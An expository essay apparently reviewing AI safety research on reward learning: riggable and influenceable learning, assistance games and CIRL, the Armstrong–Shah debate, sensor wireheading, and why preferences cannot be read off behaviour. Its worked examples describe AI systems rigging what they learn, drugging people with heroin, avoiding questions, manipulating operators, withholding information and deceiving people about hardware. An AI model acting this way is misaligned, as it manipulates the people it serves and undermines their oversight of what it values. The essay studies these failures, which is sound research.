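The theorem also applies to the chess AI. That AI has an uninfluenceable counterpart, whose prior includes environments in which an action taken before the toss changes how the coin lands. Since the counterpart has the same best behaviour, it also makes the swap and loses on purpose. A designer who wants the stricter condition to provide protection therefore has to check that the environments in the prior are believable.

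Armstrong's post adds a practical reason to distrust learning that is unriggable but influenceable. Such learning depends on a coincidence, here that the child thinks "mother says banker, father says doctor" is exactly as likely as the reverse. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and raises the chance that she would say "banker" from 50% to 80%, while the father's stays at 50%. Asking her is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 points, compared with 5.5 for asking him, so the child can steer what it learns by choosing whom to ask. If a ghost determined both answers, its diary would change both chances equally.

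### Losing on every candidate reward function

Riggable learning can lead an AI to choose an action that is worse according to every reward function it is considering. In the bottom row of the career table, suppose that asking the mother also loses the child 1 point, whichever career is right. Asking the father then scores higher under both reward functions, by 10 to 9 under the banker function and by 1 to 0 under the doctor function. The child still asks the mother, because asking her leads to the banker function and a score of 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor function and a score of 1.

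*Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an earlier post by Armstrong, described this kind of failure, and a commenter gave a version involving heroin. The designers of an AI make sure that asking a person about the drug always scores 2 points more than giving it without asking. If the AI gives the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns a reward function worth 5 for giving and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person says no, and it learns one worth −1 for giving and 1 for asking. Asking scores higher under both reward functions, but the AI compares the 5 it would get for giving with the 1 it would get for asking, so it gives the drug.

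Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if some other policy is sure to do better on every candidate reward function. They prove that the best policy under unriggable learning never does this. If it did, each reward function would have a threshold that the other policy always beats and the best policy always misses. Because the learning is unriggable, both policies lead to the same average reward function, and so to the same average threshold. The other policy would then score above that threshold and the best policy below it, which contradicts its being the best.

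They also prove that any riggable learning process can be relabelled so that it leads to such a sacrifice. A relabelling keeps the AI's evidence and its way of learning, but changes which reward function each conclusion stands for. If the learning is riggable, at some point two actions, A and B, lead to different average reward functions. The proof assigns new values to these functions as follows.

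| Reward function | Value of action A | Value of action B |
|---|---|---|
| The one the AI expects to learn after A | 1 | 2 |
| The one the AI expects to learn after B | −1 | 0 |

B is better by 1 in both rows. But the AI will judge A by the top row and B by the bottom row, so it compares 1 with 0 and picks A.

The theorem shows that no riggable way of learning is harmless with every choice of reward functions. It doesn't show that every riggable system will harm itself, because the damaging relabelling may be one that no designer would use. The original career example, without the added penalty, is riggable and contains no sacrifice.

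### How far a gap between two human models lets an AI steer

The following derivation is not from Armstrong and colleagues, who do not discuss separate human models for learning and planning. It concerns an AI that updates its beliefs with model Q and forecasts responses with model P. It assumes that every response that has some chance under P also has some chance under Q, and that under Q the AI's action has no effect on what the person wants.

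Take one reward function, and let b(h) be the AI's belief in it after the person gives response h to action a. If Q also made the forecasts, conservation of expected evidence would hold:

the sum, over responses h, of Q(h | a) × b(h) = the prior belief

But P makes the forecasts, so the belief that the AI expects to hold is the sum of P(h | a) × b(h). Subtracting the first sum from the second gives

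expected belief − prior belief = the sum, over responses h, of [P(h | a) − Q(h | a)] × b(h)

We can check this with Taylor's drug numbers. If the probability under P that the person will say "I like it" after a dose is 1, it is 0.56 higher than under Q, and the probability of "I dislike it" is 0.56 lower. The two answers lead to beliefs of 0.727 and 0.143, so the belief shifts by 0.56 × 0.727 − 0.56 × 0.143 = 0.327, from 0.4 to 0.727, as before.

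The 0.56 is the total variation distance between the two forecasts, which is the amount of probability that would have to move between responses to turn Q's forecast into P's. Since beliefs lie between 0 and 1, the shift can't exceed this distance. A tighter limit is the distance multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest beliefs that a response could produce. When there are only two responses, as here, the shift equals that product exactly.

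The tighter limit shows that the AI's trust in people's responses matters as much as the disagreement between the models, so an AI that overrates people's rationality has more room to steer. When the breakfast assistant pours a cup, P and Q differ by 0.4. With β = 1, Q's probability for "coffee drinker" can end up anywhere from 27% to 73%, so pouring moves the expected belief from 50% to 68%. With β = 3, the range is 5% to 95%, and the same disagreement moves the expected belief to 86%.

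The AI can steer what it learns only if the shift differs between the actions open to it. Suppose people answer as Q expects when the AI withholds the drug. The expected belief is then 40% without the drug and 73% with it, so the learning is riggable. If everyone instead said "I like it" whatever the AI did, the expected belief would be 73% in both cases, so the AI could not steer it. The AI would still give the drug, which would score 2.27 against 0 for withholding it, because it would be mistaken about what the person wants.

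The limit applies to beliefs, not to the harm that follows from them. In Taylor's example, any distance above about 0.17 is enough to make the AI give the drug. The limit also covers only one response, and small disagreements can add up to a large shift over a long series of exchanges.

### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, building on earlier work by Armstrong and by Everitt and Hutter. They illustrate it with three instructions about an envelope. If an AI must maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't affect which function that is. If it must maximise whatever reward function the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write its own. But if it must maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained an hour from now had nobody switched the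 AI on, nothing it writes there changes what it must maximise.

The general version needs a default policy, such as doing nothing or asking a particular question. For each environment, the designer works out which histories the default policy would produce and which reward functions the learning process would return for them. Those become the right reward functions for that environment, whatever the AI actually does. In the drug example, the default could be to withhold heroin and ask. An AI that knows everyone says "I like it" after a dose would then learn nothing from hearing it, and giving the drug would score −1 again.

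The paper tests this construction in a small simulated world of 12 squares. The agent starts with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Money lies just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. The money is worth 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and every turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Entering a parent's square counts as asking, and the first answer determines the agent's reward function. An agent that never asks keeps weighting the two functions equally.

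The researchers compared this standard agent with a counterfactual one, whose default policy is to walk to the mother. The counterfactual agent always treats the career that the mother would name as the right one, and the researchers used that as the measure of true reward. They trained both agents with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run reward of each move, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. The Q in Q-learning is unrelated to the inference model.

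| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows the answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
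| They agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows the answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard agent has already learned in training what the mother will say. It still walks over to her, because only an answer it has heard can change its reward function. The trip takes four extra turns and lowers its reward by 0.4. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions, so the trip is a sacrifice with certainty.

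The second row is more worrying. Both parents would say "doctor", and an agent that heard this could earn at most 0.7. If it doesn't ask, it still gives half weight to the banker function and so values the money at 5. It therefore avoids the question and takes the money, for a nominal reward of 4.9. Under the reward function either parent would have given it, it earns nothing and wastes a turn.

When all four combinations are equally likely, the learning is unriggable, but the standard agent can still choose between two sources that may disagree. It asks the father because he is closer. The parents agree half the time, and the agent then averages 5.2. When they disagree, it pursues the wrong career and ends up with −0.3, so its true average across both cases is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0.

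These scores follow from the layout of the grid, and "true" means only that the researchers chose the mother as the authority. If the default policy had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been correct. The experiment does show that ordinary trial and error is enough to find these plans. The agent avoided questions because that scored better, without anyone programming it to.

The paper also describes an algebraic repair that makes riggable learning unriggable. After each action, it adds a correction to the reward function that cancels the expected shift. The corrected reward function can be one that no one had in mind, such as 1.5 times one candidate minus 0.5 times another, so the AI may work against something people might want. Since the repair fixes only the averages, it also doesn't rule out a reversal like the one in the chess example.

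Uninfluenceable learning requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues point out that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the AI can influence those people. So if designers get a definition wrong, they can't correct it later without again giving the AI a way to steer what it learns.

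## Assistance games and whether a single agent avoids the problem

The rules of an assistance game fix the person's reward function before the first move, and nothing the AI does can change it. In theory, this makes the AI's learning uninfluenceable, as Armstrong and colleagues define the term. Laidlaw and colleagues go further and say that assistance games remove incentives for deception.

In 2020 Armstrong argued that a prior over human preferences is of little use by itself, because almost all of the difficulty is in updating it. The usual update rule in CIRL assumes that people know their own reward function and pursue it rationally, with some noise. Armstrong wrote that under this rule, an AI able to drug a person with heroin will find that doing so is the best policy. Rohin Shah disagreed, and the two debated it in the comments.

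### Two systems or one policy

Shah compared two designs. The first has an estimator and an actor. The estimator updates its beliefs about the reward function by assuming the person is Boltzmann-rational, and at the end of the episode it uses its final beliefs to score everything that happened. The actor has an accurate picture of the world and tries to maximize that score. The second design is a single policy. Engineers write down an assistance game that describes the world well but wrongly assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational. They find the best policy for that game and then use it with real people.

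Shah agreed that the actor would learn to push the estimator towards rewards that are easy to satisfy, such as a love of heroin. The single policy might also end up giving people heroin. For example, it might give someone the drug to find out whether they like it, misread the reaction and keep giving it. But it would not give the drug *in order to* get that reaction.

Taylor's drug numbers show the difference if we change the example so that people can report on heroin only after they have had a dose. Both designs again assume that 40% of people like heroin, but in fact everyone who gets a dose says they like it. Leaving the person alone scores 0.

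| Doses the AI could give | Single policy's score for starting | Actor's score for starting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 6.8 |

The single policy expects to lose a point on the first dose. It assigns a 44% chance to the person then saying they like heroin, in which case each further dose is worth 2.27 points, so every extra dose available adds 1 point to its expected score. With three doses available, it gives the first, the person says they like the drug, and it gives the other two. If the 40% was right, the person loses 3 points on average, as much as they would lose with the actor. When only one dose is available, the single policy doesn't give it, because there is no later dose for the person's answer to inform, while the actor does, because it already predicts the answer.

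Shah's explanation is that an assistance game has a true reward function that the AI doesn't know, so the best policy must obey conservation of expected evidence about it. An actor trained against a fixed estimator doesn't have to obey this rule, so it can trick the estimator if the estimator is badly calibrated or doesn't know something the actor has learned. Shah advised training the AI on its expected reward under the prior. In a simulation, that would mean scoring each game by the simulated person's actual reward function instead of the AI's final guess.

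Shah was also puzzled that anyone would pair a clever actor with a dumb estimator, since CIRL aims at one system that both estimates and acts. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* likewise presents CIRL as a response to problems with the older two-step plan.

### What Armstrong disputed and what each side conceded

Armstrong argued that the problem doesn't require one part of the AI to trick another, because the estimator and the actor belong to the same agent. In the heroin example, they learn together how people react to the drug and have to explain that reaction together. Both then arrive at the same compound reward, which leads the AI to force the drug on the person.

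Some behaviour that looks like rigging can be legitimate. For example, an AI may know that an operation would help a patient but be forbidden to operate without consent. It then has a reason to talk the patient into consenting, even though nothing is wrong with its learning. Armstrong noted that the hard part is defining which ways of convincing people are acceptable and what counts as consent.

Armstrong also thought that the problem would get worse as the AI learned more. People's answers depend on how a question is phrased, so the AI may learn that some wordings get a yes from a person who has never had heroin and others get a no from a person who has. If it assumes that people know their reward function and want to communicate it, it has to explain these answers with increasingly strange compound rewards. A cruder AI could ignore a person's reaction to something forced on them, but a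 Bayesian AI has to account for that reaction as soon as it can predict it, even if the reaction never occurs in front of it.

Shah had pointed out that in a single episode of the game, the person cannot first dislike heroin and later like it, because the reward function stays the same. Shah added that real people might well do this, and that it was unclear how the policy would then behave. Armstrong replied that a fixed reward function rules out very little. People want food when they are hungry and not when they are full, and one can describe this as one fixed reward function or as two that alternate. A person who is sure they would hate strawberries might come to love them after a few tries. It seems fine for an AI to argue that person into trying some, but not to force heroin on them or stop them from ever acquiring a taste. For a very capable AI, arguing and forcing may be nearly the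 same thing unless its model of humans includes our judgement of the difference.

Another participant, Charlie Steiner, objected that Armstrong was describing IRL, and that in a cooperative game, people who knew they really wanted a second dose would try to tell the AI so. Armstrong granted that this makes CIRL slightly safer, since a person can also tell the AI not to give them heroin. But an AI that can predict everything a person would say learns nothing from hearing it, and it may work out the general pattern long before it has asked about every drug.

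Shah conceded most of this, agreeing that writing down an assistance game doesn't make an AI safe and that updating on every possible reward function as if people were rational would probably be unsafe. Shah also agreed that assistance games are far from able to handle people who acquire new preferences. Shah claimed only that the best policy for a game does not rig its learning relative to that game's prior. Armstrong accepted this and added a note saying that the reply had misunderstood Shah's point.

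Armstrong's remaining reservation was that a rule can look like a prior with updates and still be easy to rig, as when the AI in the cake-or-death example believes whatever the programmer says. But that rule does not describe an assistance game, because it doesn't treat the programmer's answer as evidence of something that was already true about the programmer.

So the two had mostly been arguing about different failures, the same ones that distinguished Taylor's AI from Armstrong's in 2016. Shah's argument rules out an incentive to provoke misleading evidence, but it doesn't rule out an AI that is honestly mistaken about what people want.

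### One agent with one wrong model

An AI can be wrong about its own sensors as well as about people. *CIRL Wireheading*, by Tom Everitt (posting as tom4everitt, 2017), gives an example. Wireheading here means reaching a state where the reward the AI's sensors report differs from the one the supervisor would give. Some people had argued that CIRL should avoid this, because a CIRL agent treats its observations as evidence about the reward rather than trying to maximise them.

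The example has two states, one good and one bad. In each, the AI can move to either state or let the supervisor act. The supervisor has two actions, but both have the same effect in the good state, so the AI learns nothing about the bad state by watching the supervisor there. In the bad state the AI's sensors are faulty, so when the supervisor takes the action that should lead back to the good state, the AI observes the other action. It concludes that the supervisor prefers the bad state, and after a period of watching, it goes there and stays.

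This error comes from a single model. The AI assumes that its sensors work and forecasts accordingly, so it has no reason beforehand to prefer the evidence it would get in the bad state. It would have a reason if engineers added a forecaster that learned from logs what the sensors report in that state, while the estimator still treated those reports as accurate.

Armstrong thought the example would be better if the supervisor behaved irrationally in the bad state and the sensors worked properly. tom4everitt replied that much the same mathematics would cover drugs or propaganda. The AI could partly address the problem by trusting an estimate only after several sources agree, but this would fail if a cluster of bad states supported one another.

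In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) prove that a CIRL agent will shut down when a person needs it to if the agent knows the person's values, controls whether it shuts down, and sees everything the person sees, and if the person never asks for a shutdown needlessly. These conditions are demanding, and two small games show what can happen when the AI's prior is wrong.

An operator wants one of three actions, each equally likely, and the AI has to pick the matching one. Before the operator reports which one they want, the AI may manipulate them. With one kind of operator, manipulation shifts the report by one place, so that "first" becomes "second" and "third" becomes "first". The AI can simply shift it back. The other kind of operator needs a different correction. (Carey and Everitt's text has this operator report accurately even when manipulated, but the correction they give for it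 only works if the report shifts the other way.)

An AI that never manipulates and does as it is told scores 2/3 with either kind of operator. Manipulating and then applying the right correction scores more than 2/3, while applying the wrong one scores −2/3. Shutting down scores 0. With Carey and Everitt's payoffs, the AI usually has to be much more than 50% sure which kind of operator it faces before it will manipulate, although they say it will do so if it thinks one kind more probable. If the right correction scored 1, for example, the AI would manipulate only when it was more than 80% sure.

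The AI in these games uses one human model for both learning and planning. It satisfies Shah's condition because it doesn't expect its beliefs to shift in a convenient direction, but it still manipulates the operator because it thinks it can correct for the effects. Laidlaw and colleagues' statement about deception is therefore too broad, since the rules of the game remove one motive for manipulating people but a confident AI can have others.

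### Reading people as teachers

People may do a task differently when they know a robot is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person literal if they just do the task and pedagogic if they try to teach the robot. They label robots the same way, according to which kind of person the robot assumes it is learning from.

In their illustration, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at 50-50 and sees the person keep to the pavement. A literal robot becomes 67% confident that the grass is forbidden. A pedagogic robot becomes certain of it, which is unjustified if the person wasn't thinking about the robot.

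Milli and Dragan prove that the pedagogic robot's mistake is the worse one in any game where both players receive the same payoff. Write U(person, robot) for that payoff. Then

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

Each step follows from the definitions of the players. The first inequality holds because a pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because a literal robot is the best response to a literal person. So a literal robot paired with a pedagogic person never does worse than a pedagogic robot paired with a literal person.

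They then tried the robots on recorded behaviour from 60 people. The participants crossed a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so a robot had eight possible reward functions to choose between. In half of the design, participants were asked only to score well, and in the other half they were also paid for what a learner would earn after watching them.

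The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were, as the proof predicts. Surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic one when people were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant. Part of the reason is that not everyone taught. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who had a learner in mind. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot should still have been ahead, so people must have differed from the model in other ways too.

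None of this involves a mismatch between two models, since the robots only infer rewards and cannot provoke behaviour. But another result gives engineers a reason to create such a mismatch. Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a human model that predicted people much better, and it inferred their rewards no better. They also constructed an example, with nine observations and two human models, in which the better predictor is worse at inference. It makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the other model does, but gives the true rewards behind that behaviour a joint probability of only 12.5%, against 14.8% for the other. In such a case, an engineer who picks the best model for each job would use one for prediction and another for inference.

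### Withholding information from a fallible person

An AI with a correct model of a person may still have reason to control what that person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which neither player sees everything. In the paper, an AI interferes with observations if it gives the person less information than it could have given without giving up anything else.

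One example from Emmons and colleagues supports the optimistic view of assistance games. An AI installs software on a machine that keeps no logs, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person can then do nothing or run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without logs, the person's best choice is to do nothing. If the AI turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the pair earns half a point on average. The AI's best policy is therefore to reveal failures. Earlier work they cite shows that training on human feedback can instead reward an AI for hiding error messages.

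The result changes if people make Boltzmann-style mistakes. Suppose someone has to run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The AI can show a full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better flag. With the summary, the person expects the better flag to be worth 4.

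| What the AI shows | Values the person compares | Chance of picking the worse flag (β = 1) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 and 0 | 1.8% | 3.93 |
| Full page | 1 and 0, or 7 and 0 | 27% or 0.1% | 3.86 |

The AI therefore shows the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every value of β, there is a game in which the AI has a reason to interfere like this, even if neither player has private information. They explain the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long page, but the formula has no term for length. Under Boltzmann rationality, the person with the full page errs because they know that little is at stake. Real people may or may not behave this way.

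If the formula is right about the person, withholding the page helps them, so there is no mismatch or error. If the formula is wrong, the AI has withheld information for no benefit, because of an error in one model rather than a mismatch between two.

Another of their examples looks more like the breakfast assistant's trick. A person chooses between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors. The AI falsely makes one look like a graphics machine. It learns from the person's choice which type they prefer, and can use this later when it has to choose for them. In both cases the AI arranges a situation to get a response, but here it interprets the response correctly, so the person and the AI together gain overall from the deception. The incentive disappears if the person can tell the AI what they prefer without effort or loss, in terms it understands.

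### A robot that infers with one model and values with another

Shah's guarantee covers only the best policy for a game, and finding that policy means planning over everything the AI might come to believe. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe this as intractable in general. Engineers therefore take shortcuts, which can reintroduce a second model of the human.

In their shortcut, the robot uses a human model to infer the person's goal from one action. It then values its own actions as if the two would act from that point on as a fully informed team, or "hive mind". The robot's two assumptions about the person don't match, because someone building alone behaves differently from someone who is half of a hive mind.

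Their example is a small building task that starts with two stacked blocks. The person adds a block, then the robot adds the last one. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person and robot together gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each wrong one.

A robot that uses ordinary IRL assumes that the person builds as if alone. Someone who wants the wide shape has to put their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so a perfectly rational person starts at the side half the time. If the robot's initial belief in "wide" is b, then after seeing a block at the side,

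belief in "wide" = b ÷ (b + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

The belief cannot rise above this, even if the person is assumed to be more rational. The robot helps to build the wide shape only if its belief passes one half, which requires b to be above one third. At b = 0.2 the belief rises only to 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top. Starting on top instead would rule out the wide shape, so a person who wants it cannot get it, whatever they do.

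This happens because the inference model leaves out that the person knows a robot is watching. The mismatch isn't the cause, because the robot moves last and so has no later teamwork to be too optimistic about.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replace that model with one of a teacher who chooses a block while thinking about how an IRL robot would respond. The imagined robot makes occasional mistakes. With b = 0.2 and the robot's own β set to 1, the robot adds a second side block 34% of the time after seeing one at the side, and a second top block 12% of the time after seeing one on top. The teacher's expected payoffs are then as follows.

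| What the teacher wants | Starting at the side | Starting on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A rational teacher now has only one sensible way to start for each shape, so a robot that interprets people this way is certain of the goal after one block, whatever its starting belief. The imagined mistakes matter because, if the IRL robot were flawless and b were below one third, a teacher who wanted the tall shape would be indifferent about how to start, and the first block would not reveal the goal.

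The hive-mind assumption is provably harmless in what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable games. In these games, the teacher has at least one best action for every goal, no such action is a best action for any other goal, and using it to signal does not reduce the reward. Once a perfectly rational teacher has acted, the robot knows the goal, so the two really are a fully informed team and the robot's valuation is correct. The pair then earns as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. No pair of policies can do better, so the assumption leads to the best solution to the whole game.

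Outside such games, it is optimistic to assume that the robot will know the goal after the next move. A robot that expects this has no reason to give up reward to learn the goal, so it may fail to ask a useful question. But it also has no reason to provoke a response that it will misread. It scores its actions by what it believes now and by a future in which it knows the truth, whereas the breakfast assistant scores them by what it will mistakenly believe later. Two human models can therefore differ without giving the AI anything to exploit.

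Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also dispute the doubts about pedagogic robots. They argue that such a robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. One can check this against Milli and Dragan's ranking by calculating the average payoffs in the block example at b = 0.2, for robots that make no mistakes.

| Robot | Person builds as if alone | Person teaches |
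|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pedagogic | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The ranking holds. Someone who wants the tall shape but happens to start at the side gets the wrong building from the pedagogic robot, because it interprets the accidental start as a signal. But only the pedagogic robot lets a person get either shape every time. It seems better for people who will work with it long enough to learn how it behaves, and worse for everyone else.

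### From optimal policies to trained networks

Learning may be able to replace exact planning in some games. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. They measure success by how far the pair's total payoff falls short of what the best joint policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

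Shah thinks well of assistance games as a framework but has said that one reason for not working on them is that advanced AI will probably come from scaling up deep learning. Deep learning searches a vast range of possible programs for one that scores well in training. The guarantee would carry over only if that program reasoned like the single policy, staying uncertain about what people want and reducing that uncertainty by watching them. Nobody knows how to design this in, because engineers control only how the program behaves on the inputs they train it on.

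Emmons and colleagues cite an experiment in which neural networks trained on an assistance game developed ways to share information and ask questions. This is encouraging about behaviour in training, but many programs that don't reason as the theory requires would behave the same way there. A network that had instead learned which reactions lead to high scores would act like Shah's actor in situations where those reactions differ from what the theory's reasoning would recommend. Engineers might not be able to tell from the training record which kind of network they had.

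## Why better prediction of behaviour does not reveal what people want

The breakfast assistant's engineers could use its log to correct its forecasts, but not its conclusions about what people wanted. Similarly, the planning model P tends to improve as an AI gathers experience, while the assumptions in the inference model Q may not change. The researchers Steinhardt and Evans attribute this to training, because an algorithm trained only to predict a person's actions can do that well and still be wrong about the person's values.

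One might hope that enough behaviour would eventually settle Q too, but it doesn't.

### Opposite wants behind the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) start from the most favourable case, an AI that already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. Its P is perfect, so it can learn nothing from further observation. It still has to split the behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is their term for whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including any biases. Choosing a planner amounts to choosing Q.

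"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour. For example, a person who always picks coffee over tea may prefer coffee and choose accordingly, but the same choices fit a preference for tea combined with a planner that picks coffee regardless. Both explanations predict the same choices, so better prediction can't show which drink the person wants.

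| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Coffee 1, tea −1 |
| Perfectly irrational: always picks the worst option | Coffee −1, tea 1 |
| Takes coffee whatever the person wants | Anything at all |

All three rows predict the same choice every time, so no experiment on the person's choices can distinguish between them. Yet a helpful assistant would order coffee for the rational person and tea for the irrational one.

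The other known ambiguities in IRL are milder. Adding a constant to a reward function changes no decision, and some uncertainties disappear once the AI has watched the person in enough different environments. Watching more environments does not remove this ambiguity, because a perfectly irrational person is perfectly irrational in all of them. The possible shortfall is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes it fall short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. For example, if each drink can be worth anything from −1 to 1, ordering the wrong one can lose up to 2. Choosing by coin toss can lose up to 1 on average, and no other plan has a better worst case.

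A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, since it seems contrived to say that someone who always orders coffee prefers tea. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns any such program into one that generates the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.

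Several useless explanations come within a few lines of that limit. One combines a planner that ignores wants with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another combines a rational planner with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does. Adding two minus signs to any explanation, one to the planner and one to the reward, also reverses the reward function while predicting the same behaviour. We therefore can't distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite by preferring short programs.

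These results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could always design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. They still hold if running time is counted as well as length. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the true explanation is much longer than the useless ones. It would have to specify how strong every bias is in every situation, including why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The point about twins doesn't depend on this conjecture.

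People regularly infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that they could not have learned these from observation alone. The two researchers call these normative assumptions and think designers will have to build some into an AI. Such assumptions make the theorem less discouraging, because they easily rule out the perfectly irrational person. It is much harder to say how much keeping nine cups in ten reflects preference and how much it reflects inertia, and the theorem applies there too.

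How a person reaches a decision might provide extra evidence of what they want. In one example, a poker player with a very strong hand must call or fold against an opponent who has been betting with great confidence. The player calls. They may want the money and have worked out from the cards that they will probably win, or they may want to flatter the opponent by losing and have judged from the opponent's manner that the other hand is better. Seeing the player's reasoning would show which explanation is right, but only to someone who knew what each step referred to, and nobody has yet identified what the variables in a brain represent.

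Even a nearly correct Q may not prevent manipulation. Suppose an AI assigns 95% probability to manipulation overriding what people want, and 5% to the compound reward, under which people truly want whatever the AI makes them pursue. Leaving the person alone scores 0.60. The AI can choose which want to instil, so it looks for one that is easy to satisfy and does little damage by the person's original standards. If such a want scores 1.00 when genuine and 0.59 by the original standards, manipulation scores 0.05 × 1.00 + 0.95 × 0.59 = 0.61, which is more than 0.60, so the AI manipulates.

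### A wrong model that fits the record

Q can be wrong about what people want even when they are rational. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an AI may be mistaken about what a person is able to do, and so conclude that they chose not to do something that was never open to them. It may also be mistaken about what they know. If someone walks to a café and finds it closed, an AI that assumes they knew it was closed would take them for someone who enjoys walking.

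Long-term plans are hard to infer from behaviour because most records are short or partial. A log may show someone reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the job that followed. Even a complete record can mislead. Suppose somebody spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets two days wrong predicts 98, so an engineer who selects for accuracy will choose the model that is wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans accept that knowing the goal should also improve finer predictions, such as what the person studies and when, but warn that this can fail in practice. They give the example of language models that treated text as a chain of words, which predicted it better than models built on grammatical trees, although linguistic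 theory favours the trees.

Their most detailed example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. The AI has to infer how much she cares about finishing it.

In a simple example of what can go wrong, working has a utility of −1 for Alice, and finishing has a utility of 3 if she cares about it or 0.5 if she doesn't. She follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 3. If she is otherwise rational and cares, she gains 3 − 1 = 2 whether she works today or later, so she waits half the time. If she is otherwise rational and doesn't care, working would give her a net loss of 0.5, so she waits 82% of the time.

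But suppose the real Alice cares and counts everything after today at half its value. Working today is then worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 to her, and planning to work later is worth 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1, so she also waits 82% of the time. For eight days, "rational and doesn't care" and "cares but puts things off" give identical forecasts. They differ only on the last day, when the chance that she works is 18% under the first account and 82% under the second, which is the correct one.

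| Inference model | Belief that she cares, at the start | After eight days of waiting | After she finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with random mistakes | 50% | 2% | 10% |
| Counts the future at half value | 50% | 31% | 79% |

The model that treats Alice as rational ends up 90% confident that she doesn't care about a paper she has just written. Steinhardt and Evans ran a fuller version where the AI also had to infer how random Alice's choices were. After six days, the model that assumed she was rational was very confident that she didn't care. When she finished the paper, it returned to roughly its starting estimate, because it attributed the whole sequence to randomness. A model that allowed for this kind of discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

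A forecaster trained on thousands of people like Alice would learn to predict the last-minute rush without any theory of why it happens. If engineers attached it to the rational Q, the AI could predict that a distant deadline would make people look indifferent. If the AI scored better when the paper didn't matter, it would then have a reason to set a distant deadline.

### How much a small error matters

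Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, find that a slightly wrong Q can give either slightly wrong preferences or badly wrong ones. They represent the reward function with one or more numbers, θ, and the AI picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under its human model. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

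The negative result covers tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any set of observations and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within that limit but the AI infers a θ whose squared error is more than half the largest possible.

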